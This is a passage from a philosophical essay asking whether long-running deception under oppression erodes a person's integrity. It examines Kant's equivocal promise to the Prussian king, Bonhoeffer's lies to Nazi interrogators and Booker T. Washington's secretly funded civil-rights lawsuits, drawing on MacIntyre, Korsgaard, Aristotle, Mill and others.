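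MacIntyre also says that Kant knew people expected the king to die soon. In fact, the king lived another three years. The king was fifty when Kant, at seventy, made the promise, so Kant ran a serious risk of having to keep quiet for the rest of his life.

Sorensen and Proops argue that the phrase "as Your Majesty's loyal subject" did not limit Kant's promise. Suppose someone guarantees, "as your devoted fan", that a musician's new guitar strings will not break. If the strings break a month later, the guarantee still stands, even if the speaker is no longer a fan. The phrase describes the speaker but is not part of what the speaker guarantees (the "at-issue content", in linguists' terms). In the same way, Kant's phrase describes him, and his promise to give up writing on religion was unconditional. They add that promising to do something implies that one will do it. Since Kant intended to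 resume writing on religion if he outlived the king, they conclude that the promise was a lie.

But some phrases of this kind do set limits. If somebody says "As your tenant, I promise to keep the garden tidy", nobody expects them to weed it after moving out. Kant could say that he owed the king silence only as his subject. But a landlord understands the limit as well as the tenant does, whereas Kant was relying on the king not to notice it. Sorensen and Proops cite the rule in contract law that ambiguous wording counts against whoever drafted it. This seems fair here, since Kant had days to choose his words and the king had only the letter to go on.

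The two sides also read different versions of the letter. In the draft that Sorensen and Proops use, the phrase belongs to the sentence about Kant's surest course, and the promise comes separately afterwards. MacIntyre quotes the version in which Kant declares, as the king's faithful subject, that he will desist, which fits Kant's explanation better. The letter Kant sent may have been destroyed in the Second World War, and Sorensen and Proops acknowledge that their charge assumes it matched the draft.

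They consider another way out, based on Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment. There Kant says that a pastor must teach his church's creed in the pulpit but may criticise it in print as a scholar. Perhaps Kant promised silence as a subject and kept his freedom as a scholar. But he had promised to give up publications as well as lectures, and in the essay Kant describes publishing as what a scholar does. On this reading, his promise to give up publications would have been empty from the start.

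Kant also couldn't easily say that a promise ends when the person who received it dies. In an essay of 1793 he described a poor father looking after money for a rich man who then dies. The heirs don't need the money and would waste it, and nobody would notice if the father spent it on his family. Kant thought that a child of eight or nine could see that the father mustn't do this. The cases differ because the heirs have a claim to the money, while it is less clear who inherits a claim to Kant's silence. If anyone did, it was the next king, whose government didn't insist on it.

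The phrase probably did not limit the promise as Kant said it did, but the promise may still not have been a lie. If Kant sincerely thought the phrase limited it, he intended to keep the promise he believed he was making, and he was wrong about what his words meant rather than saying something he believed false. Sorensen and Proops accept that he may have intended to keep this weaker promise, but hold him to the stronger one he actually made. Nobody disputes that he deceived the king. Kant's younger contemporary Fichte counted all intentional deception as lying, so he would have called the promise a lie.

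### Whether Kant believed in the ban

Sorensen and Proops also argue that Kant did not believe his own theory. They think he lied about as readily as other ambitious academics of his time, and they give other examples. In the 1798 preface Kant said that he put his name to all his writings, although he had published anonymously in 1790 and nine times before that. He also claimed that the second edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* changed only the presentation, when he must have known that some of the changes were substantive. They say that if an expert on ethics doesn't believe his own theory, this is some evidence against it.

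The step from lying to disbelief relies on moral internalism, the view that people who sincerely accept a moral principle are at least somewhat moved by it. A moral externalist would say that Kant could have known lying was wrong and lied anyway without a qualm. Kant was an internalist, as Sorensen and Proops point out, but a person can be moved by a principle and still be moved more by something else. In his *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant imagines a prince who orders a man, on pain of death, to give false evidence against someone honest. Kant says the man may not be sure that he would refuse but has to admit that he could, so he recognises the duty without knowing whether he would do it. The book that offended the king also describes what Kant calls frailty, in which people accept the moral law but are too weak to follow it.

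So a lapse under threat is poor evidence that someone doesn't hold a value. It shows that fear was stronger on one occasion. Lies a person tells when not under threat are better evidence, so the claim about signing all his writings counts for more against Kant than the promise does. By 1798 the king was dead, and Kant had only his reputation to protect.

It also matters whether the person thinks they did wrong. Peter wept after denying Jesus, but Kant explained rather proudly that he had done nothing wrong. According to a newspaper story from 1848, more than forty years after Kant died, his conscience troubled him in his last years because he had once pretended to have another engagement to escape an unwelcome invitation. If the story is true, it would suggest that he took even trivial lies to heart.

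Kant's care over the phrase is evidence on the other side. If he had been happy to lie to a king whose policies he opposed, he could have made a plain promise and broken it later. Choosing words he could defend suggests that he felt somewhat bound by the ban on lying, though not enough to stop him from deceiving the king. But he may have thought of the explanation afterwards. Sorensen and Proops note that between 1794 and 1797 he went on publishing remarks about religion that came close to breaking the promise, which suggests that he was not anxious to keep it.

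Kant may have believed in a narrower rule than his critics suppose, which was never to assert what you think is false and to let other people draw their own conclusions. Someone who deceives to protect a value might narrow their idea of honesty to fit what they have done, without noticing the change. This would fail the sixth mark, keeping the value's content over time. But Kant had already distinguished lying from holding back in his 1766 letter to Mendelssohn, nearly thirty years before the king's threat, so he didn't invent the distinction to excuse himself. He did stretch it, though, because he had defended silence in the letter but sent the king a sentence designed to be misunderstood.

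Kant's own writing also sets a higher standard than not lying. In a 1791 essay on whether anyone can justify God's permitting evil, he discussed the Book of Job, which Wood (2026), in *Theodicy and Honesty*, treats as a model of sincere religious faith. Job says what he thinks, though God has let him lose everything. His friends say what they suppose a powerful listener would like to hear. Kant's letter to the king, with its professions of loyalty, sounds more like the friends than like Job.

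However, the episode did no visible damage to what Kant was protecting. He stopped avowing his views for three years, but nothing suggests that he held them less firmly. He had a manuscript on religion in his desk and published it as soon as the king died. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the book, *The Conflict of the Faculties*, his most spirited defence of intellectual freedom yet.

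### Korsgaard on dealing with evil

The promise would look different if Kant's own principles permitted some lies to wrongdoers. Korsgaard argues that they do, because his formulas have different implications for the case of the murderer at the door. A murderer who makes enquiries has to hope that the householder doesn't know he is a murderer. Even if everyone lied to murderers in this situation, the lie would still work, because he wouldn't realise that the householder had recognised him. The policy of lying is therefore compatible with the Formula of Universal Law, although Korsgaard says that it evades the test more than it passes it. The Formula of Humanity rules out every lie, since nobody can agree to be deceived. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* rejects Korsgaard's reading of the Formula of Universal Law and argues that this formula forbids the lie too.

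Korsgaard keeps both formulas but uses them for different purposes. She borrows from John Rawls, who separated the principles of a perfectly just society from those for dealing with injustice in actual ones. The Formula of Humanity is an ideal to live by in ordinary life. When living by it would make someone "a tool of evil", they may treat it as a goal to work towards instead. The Formula of Universal Law still sets a limit that nobody may cross. Keeping both formulas helps explain the regret that Williams described, because someone who rightly lies to the murderer still identifies with the ideal they departed from.

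Korsgaard also thinks that people owe it to themselves not to let a murderer exploit their honesty. This makes the duty to oneself, which forbids lying in section 9, a reason to lie. Later Kantians have written more about what self-respect requires under oppression, which bears on Booker T. Washington's case. Korsgaard's argument doesn't refute Kant's claim that lying degrades the liar. Anyone who accepted his argument about the purpose of speech would have no reason to make an exception for lies told to a murderer. But she gives a different account of what is wrong with lying, and I think it is more plausible than his.

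The king fits Korsgaard's argument less well than the murderer does, because he told Kant openly what he wanted and what would happen if Kant refused. Korsgaard says that if a murderer announces his intentions, the argument from universal law no longer applies, and one should refuse to answer. If he then forces an answer, one may lie in self-defence. A threat to a professor's position is a mild kind of force, so perhaps this covers Kant. But his method would be hard to reconcile with the Formula of Universal Law, which is supposed to hold even in bad circumstances. If all threatened scholars made promises with hidden time limits, censors would soon start asking for promises with no time limit.

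It is also unclear whether her argument covers years of deception or only a single lie. Her main example is one answer at a door. She does compare her proposal to Kant's laws of war, which allow a state to fight while keeping peace as its goal, and wars can last for years. But in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant also ruled out methods of fighting that would destroy the trust needed for a later peace. These included the use of spies, because he thought spying would continue after the war.

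Sustained deception raises similar worries. The official who says yes to a superior for twenty years will probably have to deceive colleagues, neighbours and children too, and an argument about resisting wrongdoers doesn't justify lying to these people. If many people do the same, the authorities will learn to distrust a yes and will devise harder tests. The official can also hardly claim that honesty remains a goal without trying to bring about conditions in which the lying could stop. These worries don't rule out a long deception, but the official can't justify it once at the start and then forget the question, because after a few years silence might be safe, or a transfer possible.

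Kant's case is much easier. He deceived the king once, in a letter, and after that he mostly had to keep quiet. When the danger had passed, he publicly explained what he had done.

### Played virtue and played vice

In 1798 Kant also published his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View*, which takes a surprisingly relaxed view of social pretence. The more civilised people are, he says, the more they are actors. They put on affection, modesty and respect for each other, which deceives nobody because everyone knows it isn't sincere. Kant approves because he thinks people who act out these virtues for long enough gradually acquire them. He compares such manners to small change. Only a child would take it for gold, but it is better than nothing, and people may eventually exchange it for gold.

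If pretending to have a virtue can make it real, pretending to have a vice might too. Someone who pretends to despise a persecuted group to pass among its persecutors would be practising contempt. Kant's remark seems to support this half of the habituation claim.

It doesn't follow directly, though. Kant believed that human beings never entirely lose their predisposition to good, so a person who acts kindly out of politeness already has something in them that favours the role, while a person who pretends to feel contempt, and hates doing it, has something in them that resists it. But the person among persecutors has to convince others, which polite people don't need to do, and a more convincing performance may affect the performer more. We can't tell from Kant's remark which of these differences matters more. That depends on how pretence changes attitudes, which psychologists have tested.

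Kant does warn that although we may tolerate the appearance of goodness in other people, we must be merciless about it in ourselves. This returns to his worry about the inner lie, and it suggests that concealers are in most danger when they start telling themselves what they tell the authorities. Kant gave himself little opportunity to do this. He promised the king silence about religion, but he did not start preaching orthodoxy. He even avoided church services. Sorensen and Proops mention that as rector of the university he was supposed to attend on ceremonial occasions, and that he repeatedly claimed to be indisposed.

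## Bonhoeffer in the conspiracy against Hitler

Whereas Kant deceived his king in one letter, Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a Lutheran pastor and theologian, worked under cover in German military intelligence for more than two years and kept deceiving his interrogators after his arrest. He is a good test of the erosion objection because he cared a great deal about honesty before he began deceiving people.

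In August 1934, eighteen months after Hitler came to power, Bonhoeffer wrote to the Danish bishop Ammundsen about a coming church conference. He worried that Hitler's opponents in the German church would hold back for fear of seeming unpatriotic. He wanted them to say openly that people would soon have to choose between National Socialism and Christianity, even if their organisation in Germany was dissolved as a result. "Only complete truth and truthfulness will help us now," he wrote. *Bonhoeffer on Truth and Politics* (Hauerwas, 2002) quotes the letter at length.

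A few years later Bonhoeffer was working for the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, where some senior officers were plotting against Hitler. The editors' introduction to his *Who Can Resist Temptation?* (1942) says he tried to put western governments in touch with the military resistance and prepare the way for peace negotiations. His official job was to gather intelligence, and *Three Rival Versions of Moral Reasoning* (Puffer, 2019) mentions that he produced fictitious travel diaries for his reports.

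The Gestapo arrested Bonhoeffer on 5 April 1943. According to *Telling the Truth in Political Campaigns* (2020), a study handout from St. Andrew Lutheran Church, the military prosecutor Manfred Roeder first asked him about Operation 7, in which fourteen people whom the Nazis classed as "non-Aryans" had travelled to Switzerland on the pretext of working for military intelligence. Roeder then tried to show that Bonhoeffer's exemption from military service, meant for civilians doing work essential to the war, was a sham. The government could prove Bonhoeffer's part in the resistance only after it investigated the attempt on Hitler's life of 20 July 1944. It hanged him at Flossenbürg concentration camp on 9 April 1945.

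According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Bonhoeffer is now widely known as one of the few Christian martyrs of the period. Augustine used the martyrs to argue against lying to persecutors, but people honour Bonhoeffer as a martyr even though he lied to his persecutors.

### "Are we still of any use?"

At the end of 1942, a few months before his arrest, Bonhoeffer wrote an essay for his closest friends in the resistance about what ten years of Nazi rule had taught them. Broadleaf Books' *After Ten Years* translates one line as "We have become cunning and learned the arts of obfuscation and equivocal speech." An older version, in Barnett (2019), *22 December 1942 Dietrich Bonhoeffer's Christmas Letter "After Ten Years"*, has "equivocation and pretence". Bonhoeffer adds that experience has made them suspicious of people, that they have often failed to speak "a true and open word", and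 that unbearable conflicts have worn them down or even made them cynical.

Bonhoeffer then raises the erosion objection against himself by asking whether he and his friends are still of any use. He says they will need "simple, uncomplicated, and honest human beings", not geniuses, cynics or cunning tacticians. He does not know whether he and his friends will have enough inner strength left, or be honest enough with themselves, to become like that again.

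### The child and the teacher

Bonhoeffer returned to the subject in prison. In letters from November and December 1943, he mentioned an essay on what it means to tell the truth. Roeder's interrogations had prompted him to begin it, and he never finished it.

Bonhoeffer's main example is a child whose teacher asks, in front of the class, whether the child's father often comes home drunk. It is true, but the child says no. Bonhoeffer thinks the teacher had no business asking, because a family has secrets that a school should respect. Someone older might have found an answer that protected the family without breaking the school's rules, but this is too much to expect of a child. He accepts that the answer is a lie, but says that it "contains more truth" than betraying the father would have, and that the blame falls entirely on the teacher.

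For Bonhoeffer, a lie contradicts reality as God made it, including the relationship between the speaker and the person asking. He thinks the usual definition, a mismatch between thought and speech, is inadequate. A notorious liar who for once tells the truth in order to mislead is therefore still lying, and so is someone who makes a correct but deliberately ambiguous statement. By this test Kant's careful phrase to the king was a lie, though perhaps, like the child's, an excusable one.

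Readers may suspect that Bonhoeffer, who was under interrogation when he wrote the essay, was excusing himself. Joseph Fletcher, who thought that the right act depends on the situation, said the essay was as radical as any Christian relativist could wish. Hauerwas, who draws on Bonhoeffer to defend the Christian refusal to lie, thinks Fletcher misread it. Bonhoeffer admits that his idea of a "living" truth is dangerous, because people may tailor the truth to suit themselves, and he insists that a lie is something objective. The essay can also make people more candid. *What is Meant by Telling the Truth* (2003), an article in Studies in Christian Ethics, recommends using it to overcome doctors' reluctance to admit their mistakes to patients.

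The example of the child doesn't quite fit Bonhoeffer's own position, though. Inexperience excuses the child, but Bonhoeffer, at thirty-seven, couldn't claim it. If he had an excuse, it was that no honest answer would have kept the conspiracy hidden. When Bishop Firmus told the emperor's officers that he would neither lie nor betray the man he was hiding, he revealed that he was hiding someone. A similar answer from Bonhoeffer would have alerted Roeder to the conspiracy.

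Bonhoeffer also thought some kinds of openness had nothing to do with honesty, and that only a cynic claims to speak the truth at all times and places. In December 1943 he described a fellow prisoner who told him everything, including each time he had cried. Bonhoeffer found this unhealthy, and wrote that God made clothes for people and that many things in human life ought to stay covered.

Bonhoeffer says in the essay that telling the truth "is something which must be learnt". Good character isn't enough, in his view, because speakers also have to see who is asking and what right that person has to an answer, and that takes practice. Conspirators got a great deal of this practice, which complicates the erosion objection. Years of judging whom to trust might have made Bonhoeffer better at lying and also better at telling the truth, as he understood it.

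### How lying might make a liar

The habituation claim starts from Book II of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which argues that nobody is morally virtuous by nature. A stone naturally falls and can't be trained to rise, however often someone throws it upwards, but people can be trained. They become good-tempered or irascible through how they behave when provoked. Aristotle writes that "states of character arise out of like activities".

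In his chapter on truthfulness in Book IV (Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of truthfulness*), Aristotle sets aside honesty in business, which he assigns to justice, and looks at how people present themselves. A boaster claims more than he has, an ironical man disclaims what he has, and a truthful man is "always himself" in word and deed. He tells the truth even when nothing depends on it, because that is his character, and Aristotle expects him to be even more reliable when something important does.

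Together, these passages imply that living under a cover story endangers a person's character, because a cover story consists mostly of small lies. An agent has to invent reasons for a journey, look pleased at the wrong news and fill a diary with meetings that never happened. Most of these are untruths about himself, and Aristotle's truthful man shows his character in small matters. If repetition forms character, after a few years the agent will have become someone who says whatever suits the occasion, although he never decided to.

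John Stuart Mill raises a related worry in a passage of *Utilitarianism* that MacIntyre quotes. Mill says that cultivating a "sensitive feeling on the subject of veracity" is one of the most useful things people can do, and that weakening it is one of the most harmful. He adds that every departure from the truth, even an unintentional one, makes human assertion a little less trustworthy. This feeling can fade while the belief behind it remains. A spy who felt sick after the first lie may feel nothing after the hundredth and still believe that lying is wrong.

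Mill's chief exception to the rule against lying was when withholding a fact would save someone, especially someone other than the liar, from great and undeserved harm, and the fact could be withheld only by denying it. His examples were keeping information from a wrongdoer and bad news from someone dangerously ill. Lies to Roeder about the fourteen refugees fit this exception well. But a justified lie can still weaken the liar's feeling for the truth, so the exception doesn't settle whether such lies damage integrity.

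Mill's evidence about what lying does to people was poor because it rested on prejudice rather than observation. He called habitual lying "a vice of slaves" and attributed it to everyone who was uneducated and subjected, a group in which he included the whole of the East and most of Europe. But he also credited English workers with being ashamed of the lies they told. If he was right about that, people can lie a good deal and still be ashamed of it, which supports the other side.

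### The reluctant liar

Defenders of protective deception can also cite Aristotle in reply. Later in Book II, he says that to act justly, people must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character. Merely doing what a just person would do is not enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* similarly explains that *hexis*, his word for a virtue, means an active condition, not a mindless routine.

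If choice and reasons matter this much to virtue, they should matter to vice as well. Aristotle supports this in his chapter on truthfulness, where he says that what makes someone a true boaster is "not his faculty of boasting, but his preference for boasting", and that the true liar delights in falsehood itself. Someone who hates lying, but lies to keep fourteen people out of a death camp, lacks that preference.

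This is the best reply to the habituation claim, but the passage in Book II doesn't support it as well as it seems to. Aristotle asks there how people can become just by doing just acts if they must already be just to do them. He answers that learners can do the acts before they can do them as a just person would. A child who shares toys because a parent insists isn't generous yet, but the sharing may help to make the child generous. So actions can build a trait in someone who doesn't yet have the motives that go with it. By the same reasoning, telling lies reluctantly could help to make someone a liar.

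The defender can answer that children who share come to see the point of it and begin to enjoy it, whereas a reluctant liar may go on seeing each lie as a bad thing and get no pleasure from it. But a man who has just fooled a hostile prosecutor might well enjoy that. The acts in which Bonhoeffer practised lying were also practice in risking his life for other people and keeping faith with his friends, and Aristotle doesn't say which description of an act determines the character it produces.

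He also recognises people who lie for honour or gain without loving falsehood. How severely he blames them depends on what they want, but he doesn't excuse them because they have a further aim. The chapter doesn't discuss people who lie to save a life.

A more troublesome answer for the defender is that frequent lying can change people whatever their motives, even if they detest every lie. They get better at it. Lying probably also gets easier (psychologists have tested this in the laboratory), so that a lie comes to mind sooner, even when the truth would do no harm. And someone who lies every day knows how little an honest manner proves, and may stop trusting other people's.

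These changes don't make someone a liar in Aristotle's sense. Skill at lying is harmless by itself, just as a locksmith who can open any door needn't be a burglar. Finding it easy to lie is more worrying, because most people are honest partly because lying is awkward and frightening. Suspicion doesn't make a person less honest, but it does make it harder to be open with anybody.

### Which of these Bonhoeffer reports

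Bonhoeffer plainly reports the conspirators' skill at deception and their suspicion of others. He doesn't say that lying had become easy, and his mention of unbearable conflicts suggests it hadn't for some of them. He also doesn't say that they had come to prefer lying, since he hopes to return to simple honesty. His most damaging admission is that they had often failed to speak openly to people, because he doesn't limit this to Nazis. He may mean that they had also concealed things from people who could safely have heard the truth.

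It may also mean that the conspirators were careful, since a stray remark to a harmless neighbour could get someone killed. One would have to watch the same people after the danger had passed to tell caution from habit, as observers later did in countries coming out of communist rule.

It is also hard to know how much of the damage lying caused. The first thing on Bonhoeffer's list is that he and his friends had been "silent witnesses of evil deeds", which is a failure to speak rather than a deception. Their suspicion of others could have come from being betrayed, which he says elsewhere in the essay few of them had escaped. The essay covers ten years, and he had worked in intelligence for only the last two or so. He also writes as "we" throughout, so it isn't clear how much of the list he would have applied to himself. Barnett suggests that he may have wondered whether he had been right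 to return to Germany and join military intelligence. Collegeville Institute's *Theology in Uncertain Times*, an interview about the essay, interprets the passage partly as a warning against despair that urges people to do what they can without letting their failings paralyse them. On that reading, Bonhoeffer was encouraging his friends to recover their honesty and had not concluded that it was gone.

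The same essay contains evidence against the objection. Augustine had predicted that if Christians allowed lies against heretics, every brother would come to suspect every other. Bonhoeffer agrees that mistrust had poisoned the air, but he says that where he and his friends broke through it, they found "a trust hitherto utterly undreamed of" and learned to put their lives in each other's hands. He calls sowing mistrust one of the most reprehensible things a person can do. He still seems to care about honesty. If anything, deceiving the regime seems to have made him and his friends value truthfulness among themselves more, though it also meant they were truthful with fewer people.

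Bonhoeffer also thought that Germans who stayed out of the struggle were in at least as much danger of corruption as the conspirators. A man who retreats into private virtue has to ignore the injustice around him and keep quiet about it, and he can keep himself clean only by deceiving himself. Others who have only their conscience to rely on end up deceiving it to avoid despair, though a bad conscience "may be stronger and more wholesome than a deceived one". Kant had called such self-deception the inner lie and thought it the worst kind of lie. A conspirator had obvious reasons to believe all this, and Bonhoeffer gives no examples. But he was surely right that a person could live through the Nazi years without ever lying to the Gestapo and still damage his integrity badly.

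### MacIntyre's rule

MacIntyre wanted a rule that would respect both the tradition that forbids every lie and the one that permits a few. In the second of his 1994 lectures, he proposed that people should be completely truthful in all their relationships, and should lie to aggressors only to protect those truthful relationships, and only if no less harmful defence would work.

MacIntyre's example is a Dutch housewife under the German occupation. She took in her Jewish neighbour's child and promised to act as its parent just before the Nazis arrested the neighbour and sent her to a death camp. When a Nazi official asks the housewife whether all the children in the house are her own, she says they are. MacIntyre can't help judging that she would have failed in her duty if she had done anything else.

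The rule is meant to explain why. The child depends on her and is entitled to trust her to do what its protection requires, and the official is attacking that relationship. She then has to ask whether a defence will work and whether it does more harm than necessary. MacIntyre thinks that if killing the official had been the only effective defence, it would have been her duty to kill him. But killing him would have brought reprisals on the whole community, including the children, while a convincing lie protects the child and hurts nobody. He says the lie is not an exception to a rule about truthfulness, because it serves the same purpose that truthfulness serves at other times.

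MacIntyre also argues that people who refuse ever to lie or fight usually depend on others who will. The pacifist Quakers who governed Pennsylvania in the early eighteenth century had to protect the settlers, so they hired other men to fight. MacIntyre admires them and doubts that anyone else with such principles could have avoided this. The fourteen refugees of Operation 7 similarly needed somebody to lie for them. Coyle (2025), in *On the Ethics of Lying*, is not persuaded that anyone may lie even to Nazis searching for Jewish refugees. Coyle examines seven philosophical grounds for forbidding lies and finds that only one seems to permit this lie, but thinks the strongest ground against lying is theological, which leaves the disagreement between Augustine and his critics largely unchanged.

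MacIntyre's example of the housewife is much simpler than a life of concealment. If the child stays for three years, she will also have to mislead the grocer, the school and the parents of other children, and may have to teach the child to lie. Most of these people aren't aggressors. MacIntyre could say that anyone who might give the secret away is a threat to the child, but then nearly everyone would count as an aggressor and the rule would hardly restrict her.

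MacIntyre also makes his own claim about habituation, that people who lack integrity with strangers will at least endanger, and often corrupt, their integrity with friends. If so, it is hard to see why lying to aggressors should be safe. He would presumably reply that the housewife is practising the defence of a truthful relationship. That may well protect her from becoming someone who likes to lie, but she will still get better at lying.

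Bonhoeffer's answers to Roeder satisfy the rule fairly easily. Roeder was acting for a murderous government, and the lies protected people who had trusted Bonhoeffer with their lives. The lies also worked for more than a year. Silence would have pointed to the conspiracy, and he had little means of using force from a prison cell.

Bonhoeffer's exemption from military service is a harder case because it helped the plot but also kept him out of Hitler's army. MacIntyre's rule allows lies that protect truthful relationships, but it doesn't cover lies that protect the liar's own conscience. This matters for the official who says yes to stay out of the re-education camp. His lie protects something MacIntyre recognises only if he has told someone, such as a few friends, what he really thinks. Otherwise he has no truthful relationship, at least on this subject, for the lie to protect. The rule therefore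 leaves out some of the loneliest people who deceive to keep their values, though it isn't obvious that they have less reason to lie.

Bonhoeffer's own standard was stricter about how long a deception could last. In *After Ten Years* he says that every historically important action breaks some basic law of human life together. Those who break it may accept the guilt as unavoidable and restore the law as soon as possible. If they instead turn necessity into a principle, the law will sooner or later destroy them. He thinks these laws tolerate only "a very brief, singular" breach. By the end of 1942 the conspirators' deception was long-running and repeated, so he had reason to worry.

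### Regret and burdened virtues

MacIntyre says the Dutch housewife did her duty, and he doesn't ask how she ought to feel about it. Bonhoeffer thought for a time that a person who lies for other people's sake becomes guilty and must accept the guilt. He wrote this in drafts of his *Ethics* while he was writing fake travel diaries for the Abwehr. Some readers have taken the idea as his justification for joining the plot against Hitler. Puffer argues that it was a short-lived thought experiment, which Bonhoeffer criticised and reworked in later chapters. Even so, Bonhoeffer still thought at the end of 1942 that acting responsibly could make a person guilty, because *After Ten Years* speaks of God's forgiveness for someone who becomes a sinner in this way.

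Rosalind Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) offers a way to explain such feelings without concluding that the person acted wrongly. She separates what someone should do from whether they will have anything to regret afterward. A good person may choose correctly between two bad options and still owe an apology or amends, and will feel distress. Hursthouse calls this a remainder. The worst cases, which she calls tragic dilemmas, will mar the life of even a perfectly good person. Their regret shows that they still take seriously what they had to give up.

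If Hursthouse is right, some of the apparent damage in *After Ten Years* is evidence that Bonhoeffer's honesty was intact. A man who had become a liar wouldn't mind having learned to deceive. Bonhoeffer clearly minded, as Peter did and as Kant, by his own account, did not. But regret is evidence for only one of the six marks, the feeling of breach. A person can regret every lie and still tell more each year, and may even come to treat the regret as proof of underlying honesty.

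Regret may also be a symptom of harm. *The Bonhoeffer Dilemma* draws partly on the idea of moral injury to interpret Bonhoeffer's shift from pacifism to accepting that violence may be necessary. Moral injury is the lasting harm that people can suffer from doing or witnessing things they believe are wrong.

Lisa Tessman's *Burdened Virtues* (2005) describes a related harm. Aristotle expected the virtues to benefit the people who have them. Tessman argues that oppression can break this connection, because the traits people need to survive or resist it can make their own lives worse. Lasting anger, one of her examples, may be the best response to injustice available to a person and still do that person a lot of harm.

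Cunning and suspicion seem to fit this description. Bonhoeffer's circle needed these traits because a frank and trusting conspirator would have got his friends killed, but he says they were unsuited to the life he hoped would come afterwards. It may be generous to call them virtues. Suspicion is a sensible precaution if a person can put it aside once the danger is over, but lasting suspicion is closer to an injury.

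But Tessman's idea distinguishes two losses that the erosion objection tends to conflate. Years of deception might leave someone lonelier and more wary without changing their values, in which case the lying has harmed them greatly but still served its purpose. Bonhoeffer feared something worse, because he doubted whether he and his friends could become honest again. He never had the chance to find out, as he died a month before the war in Europe ended.

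## Booker T. Washington's public submission and secret lawsuits

Bonhoeffer knew when he was deceiving people and worried about what it was doing to him. But someone who pretends well for long enough may no longer be sure they are only pretending. The American educator Booker T. Washington is a good test of this. For twenty years he advised Black Southerners to put off demanding equal rights, and for much of that time he secretly paid lawyers to demand those rights in court.

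Washington, born a slave in Virginia in 1856, took charge of a new school for Black students at Tuskegee, Alabama, in 1881 and built it up with gifts from rich Northerners. A speech in Atlanta in 1895 made him the most prominent Black leader in the country. According to Alabama Heritage, he told a mixed audience that in purely social matters the races could be "as separate as the fingers", and he described Black people as "faithful, law-abiding, and unresentful". The historian Steven Hahn writes in The New Republic's *Up from History* that Washington also called agitation for social equality "the extremest folly" and said the federal government had been wrong to give Black men the vote. At the time, Southern states were taking that vote away and segregating public places by law, and white mobs were lynching Black people in record numbers.

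### Fighting in secret

Washington's secretary used false names to pass money and coded instructions to lawyers. According to American Heritage's *Uncle Tom?* (1968), Washington used assumed names even in private letters, partly because the white moderates who sometimes helped him also had to stay hidden. In 1900 the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, then a friend of Washington's, wanted to take action against a railway that had refused him a sleeping-car ticket. Washington's associates urged Washington to give up on a lawsuit. Washington appeared to agree, then gave Du Bois legal contacts and delivered the money for them by hand. Robert Brown tells this story in his introduction to a late essay by Du Bois (Du Bois and Brown, 2011, *The Social Significance of Booker T. Washington*).

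Washington's autobiography *Up from Slavery* (1901) ends with a speech he gave in Richmond, Virginia, to an audience that included the state's legislators. He says he brought them a message of "hope and cheer". He doesn't mention that a hundred dollars of the speech's proceeds went to a fund for challenging grandfather clauses, which let a man vote if his grandfather had voted and so excluded most descendants of slaves. Virginia was about to adopt such a clause or something similar, so the legislators had unknowingly helped fund challenges to the kind of law they were planning.

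Washington had good reason for secrecy. According to American Heritage, if he had fought these cases openly, "he would have been run out of the South". In 1904 his congressman, J. Thomas Heflin, told a crowd at the Tuskegee courthouse that if Washington interfered in the election, "there is a way of stopping him".

Washington could also be careful about his wording. When a lynch mob chased a Black lawyer in Tuskegee in 1895, Washington had the man hidden off campus so that he could truthfully tell the mob he wasn't hiding the lawyer. *The Secret Life of Booker T. Washington* adds that Black newspaper editors attacked Washington for refusing the man shelter, and that he could never correct them without endangering the school.

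The suits Washington paid for had mixed results. Alabama's constitution of 1901 set new tests for voters. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, a man had to have fought in a war, be descended from someone who had, or be of "good character" and understand the duties of a citizen. Local officials decided who passed. Jackson Giles sued when the registrars turned him away. Pildes, in *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon*, describes him as a literate janitor at the federal courthouse in Montgomery who had voted in the city for years.

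In *Giles v. Harris* (1903) the Supreme Court ruled against Giles. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the whole registration system was a fraud, as Giles said, the Court couldn't cure it by adding one more name to the list. He wrote that relief from a political wrong on this scale would have to come from the people of the state or from Congress. Giles then sued for damages, but in *Giles v. Teasley* (1904) the Court decided it had no jurisdiction to overturn the Alabama courts' rejection of his claim. Pildes thinks the first decision was a disaster, because it treated political rights as something courts couldn't enforce and allowed Southern states to remove Black citizens almost entirely from politics.

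*Rogers v. Alabama* (1904) went better. The Court ordered a new trial for a convicted Black man because officials had deliberately kept qualified Black men off the jury. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Booker T. Washington's Secret Litigation Donations* quotes Washington saying the decision gave Black people "a hopefulness that means a great deal". The lawyer Wilford Smith argued all three cases, according to *Wilford Horace Smith*.

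Giles may never have known who was helping him. Election Law Blog says Washington's payments added to Giles's funds "with or without his knowledge". When Giles lost, the courts charged him $119.80 in costs.

Little of this required Washington to lie outright. He may have sincerely thought agitation was a bad tactic, and he kept quiet about the lawsuits in his autobiography. But he wanted white readers to draw a false conclusion about him, and many did. The novelist William Dean Howells praised him for advising Black Americans "to forego politics, at least for the present". Washington's claim that Black people were not resentful comes closest to a lie, since he must have known many who were bitter.

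Washington was also more outspoken than his reputation suggests. The National Park Service notes that he wrote to three state legislatures to protest against disfranchisement. *Booker T. Washington biographer explains his fresh approach* quotes his response to the Supreme Court's 1896 ruling in favour of segregated railway cars, in which he wrote that the Court might as well have put bald men in one car and red-haired men in another. White Southerners could therefore have discovered that he disliked segregation and disfranchisement, but he hid how far he was prepared to go to oppose them.

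### Du Bois on what deception costs

Du Bois became Washington's best-known critic, but he understood why Black Southerners might deceive white people. In *The Souls of Black Folk* (Du Bois, 1903) he wrote, "Deception is the natural defence of the weak against the strong." The deaths of Denmark Vesey and Nat Turner, who had organised slave revolts, had shown that force was hopeless, and political defences were disappearing. A young Black Southerner who wanted to succeed therefore had to flatter people, smile at petty insults and guard his real thoughts "in whispers". Du Bois accepted that such deception could bring work and perhaps some peace. But he said that medieval peasants had used the same defence, and that it "left its stamp on their character for centuries".

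Du Bois applied the habituation claim to a whole people but offered no evidence about the peasants. He clearly blamed the white South, which, he wrote, had long used deception against its Northern conquerors and had built a society in which honesty was dangerous for Black people. He also thought the freer North had its own moral danger, since Black people who could speak openly there often became bitter and saw no way forward.

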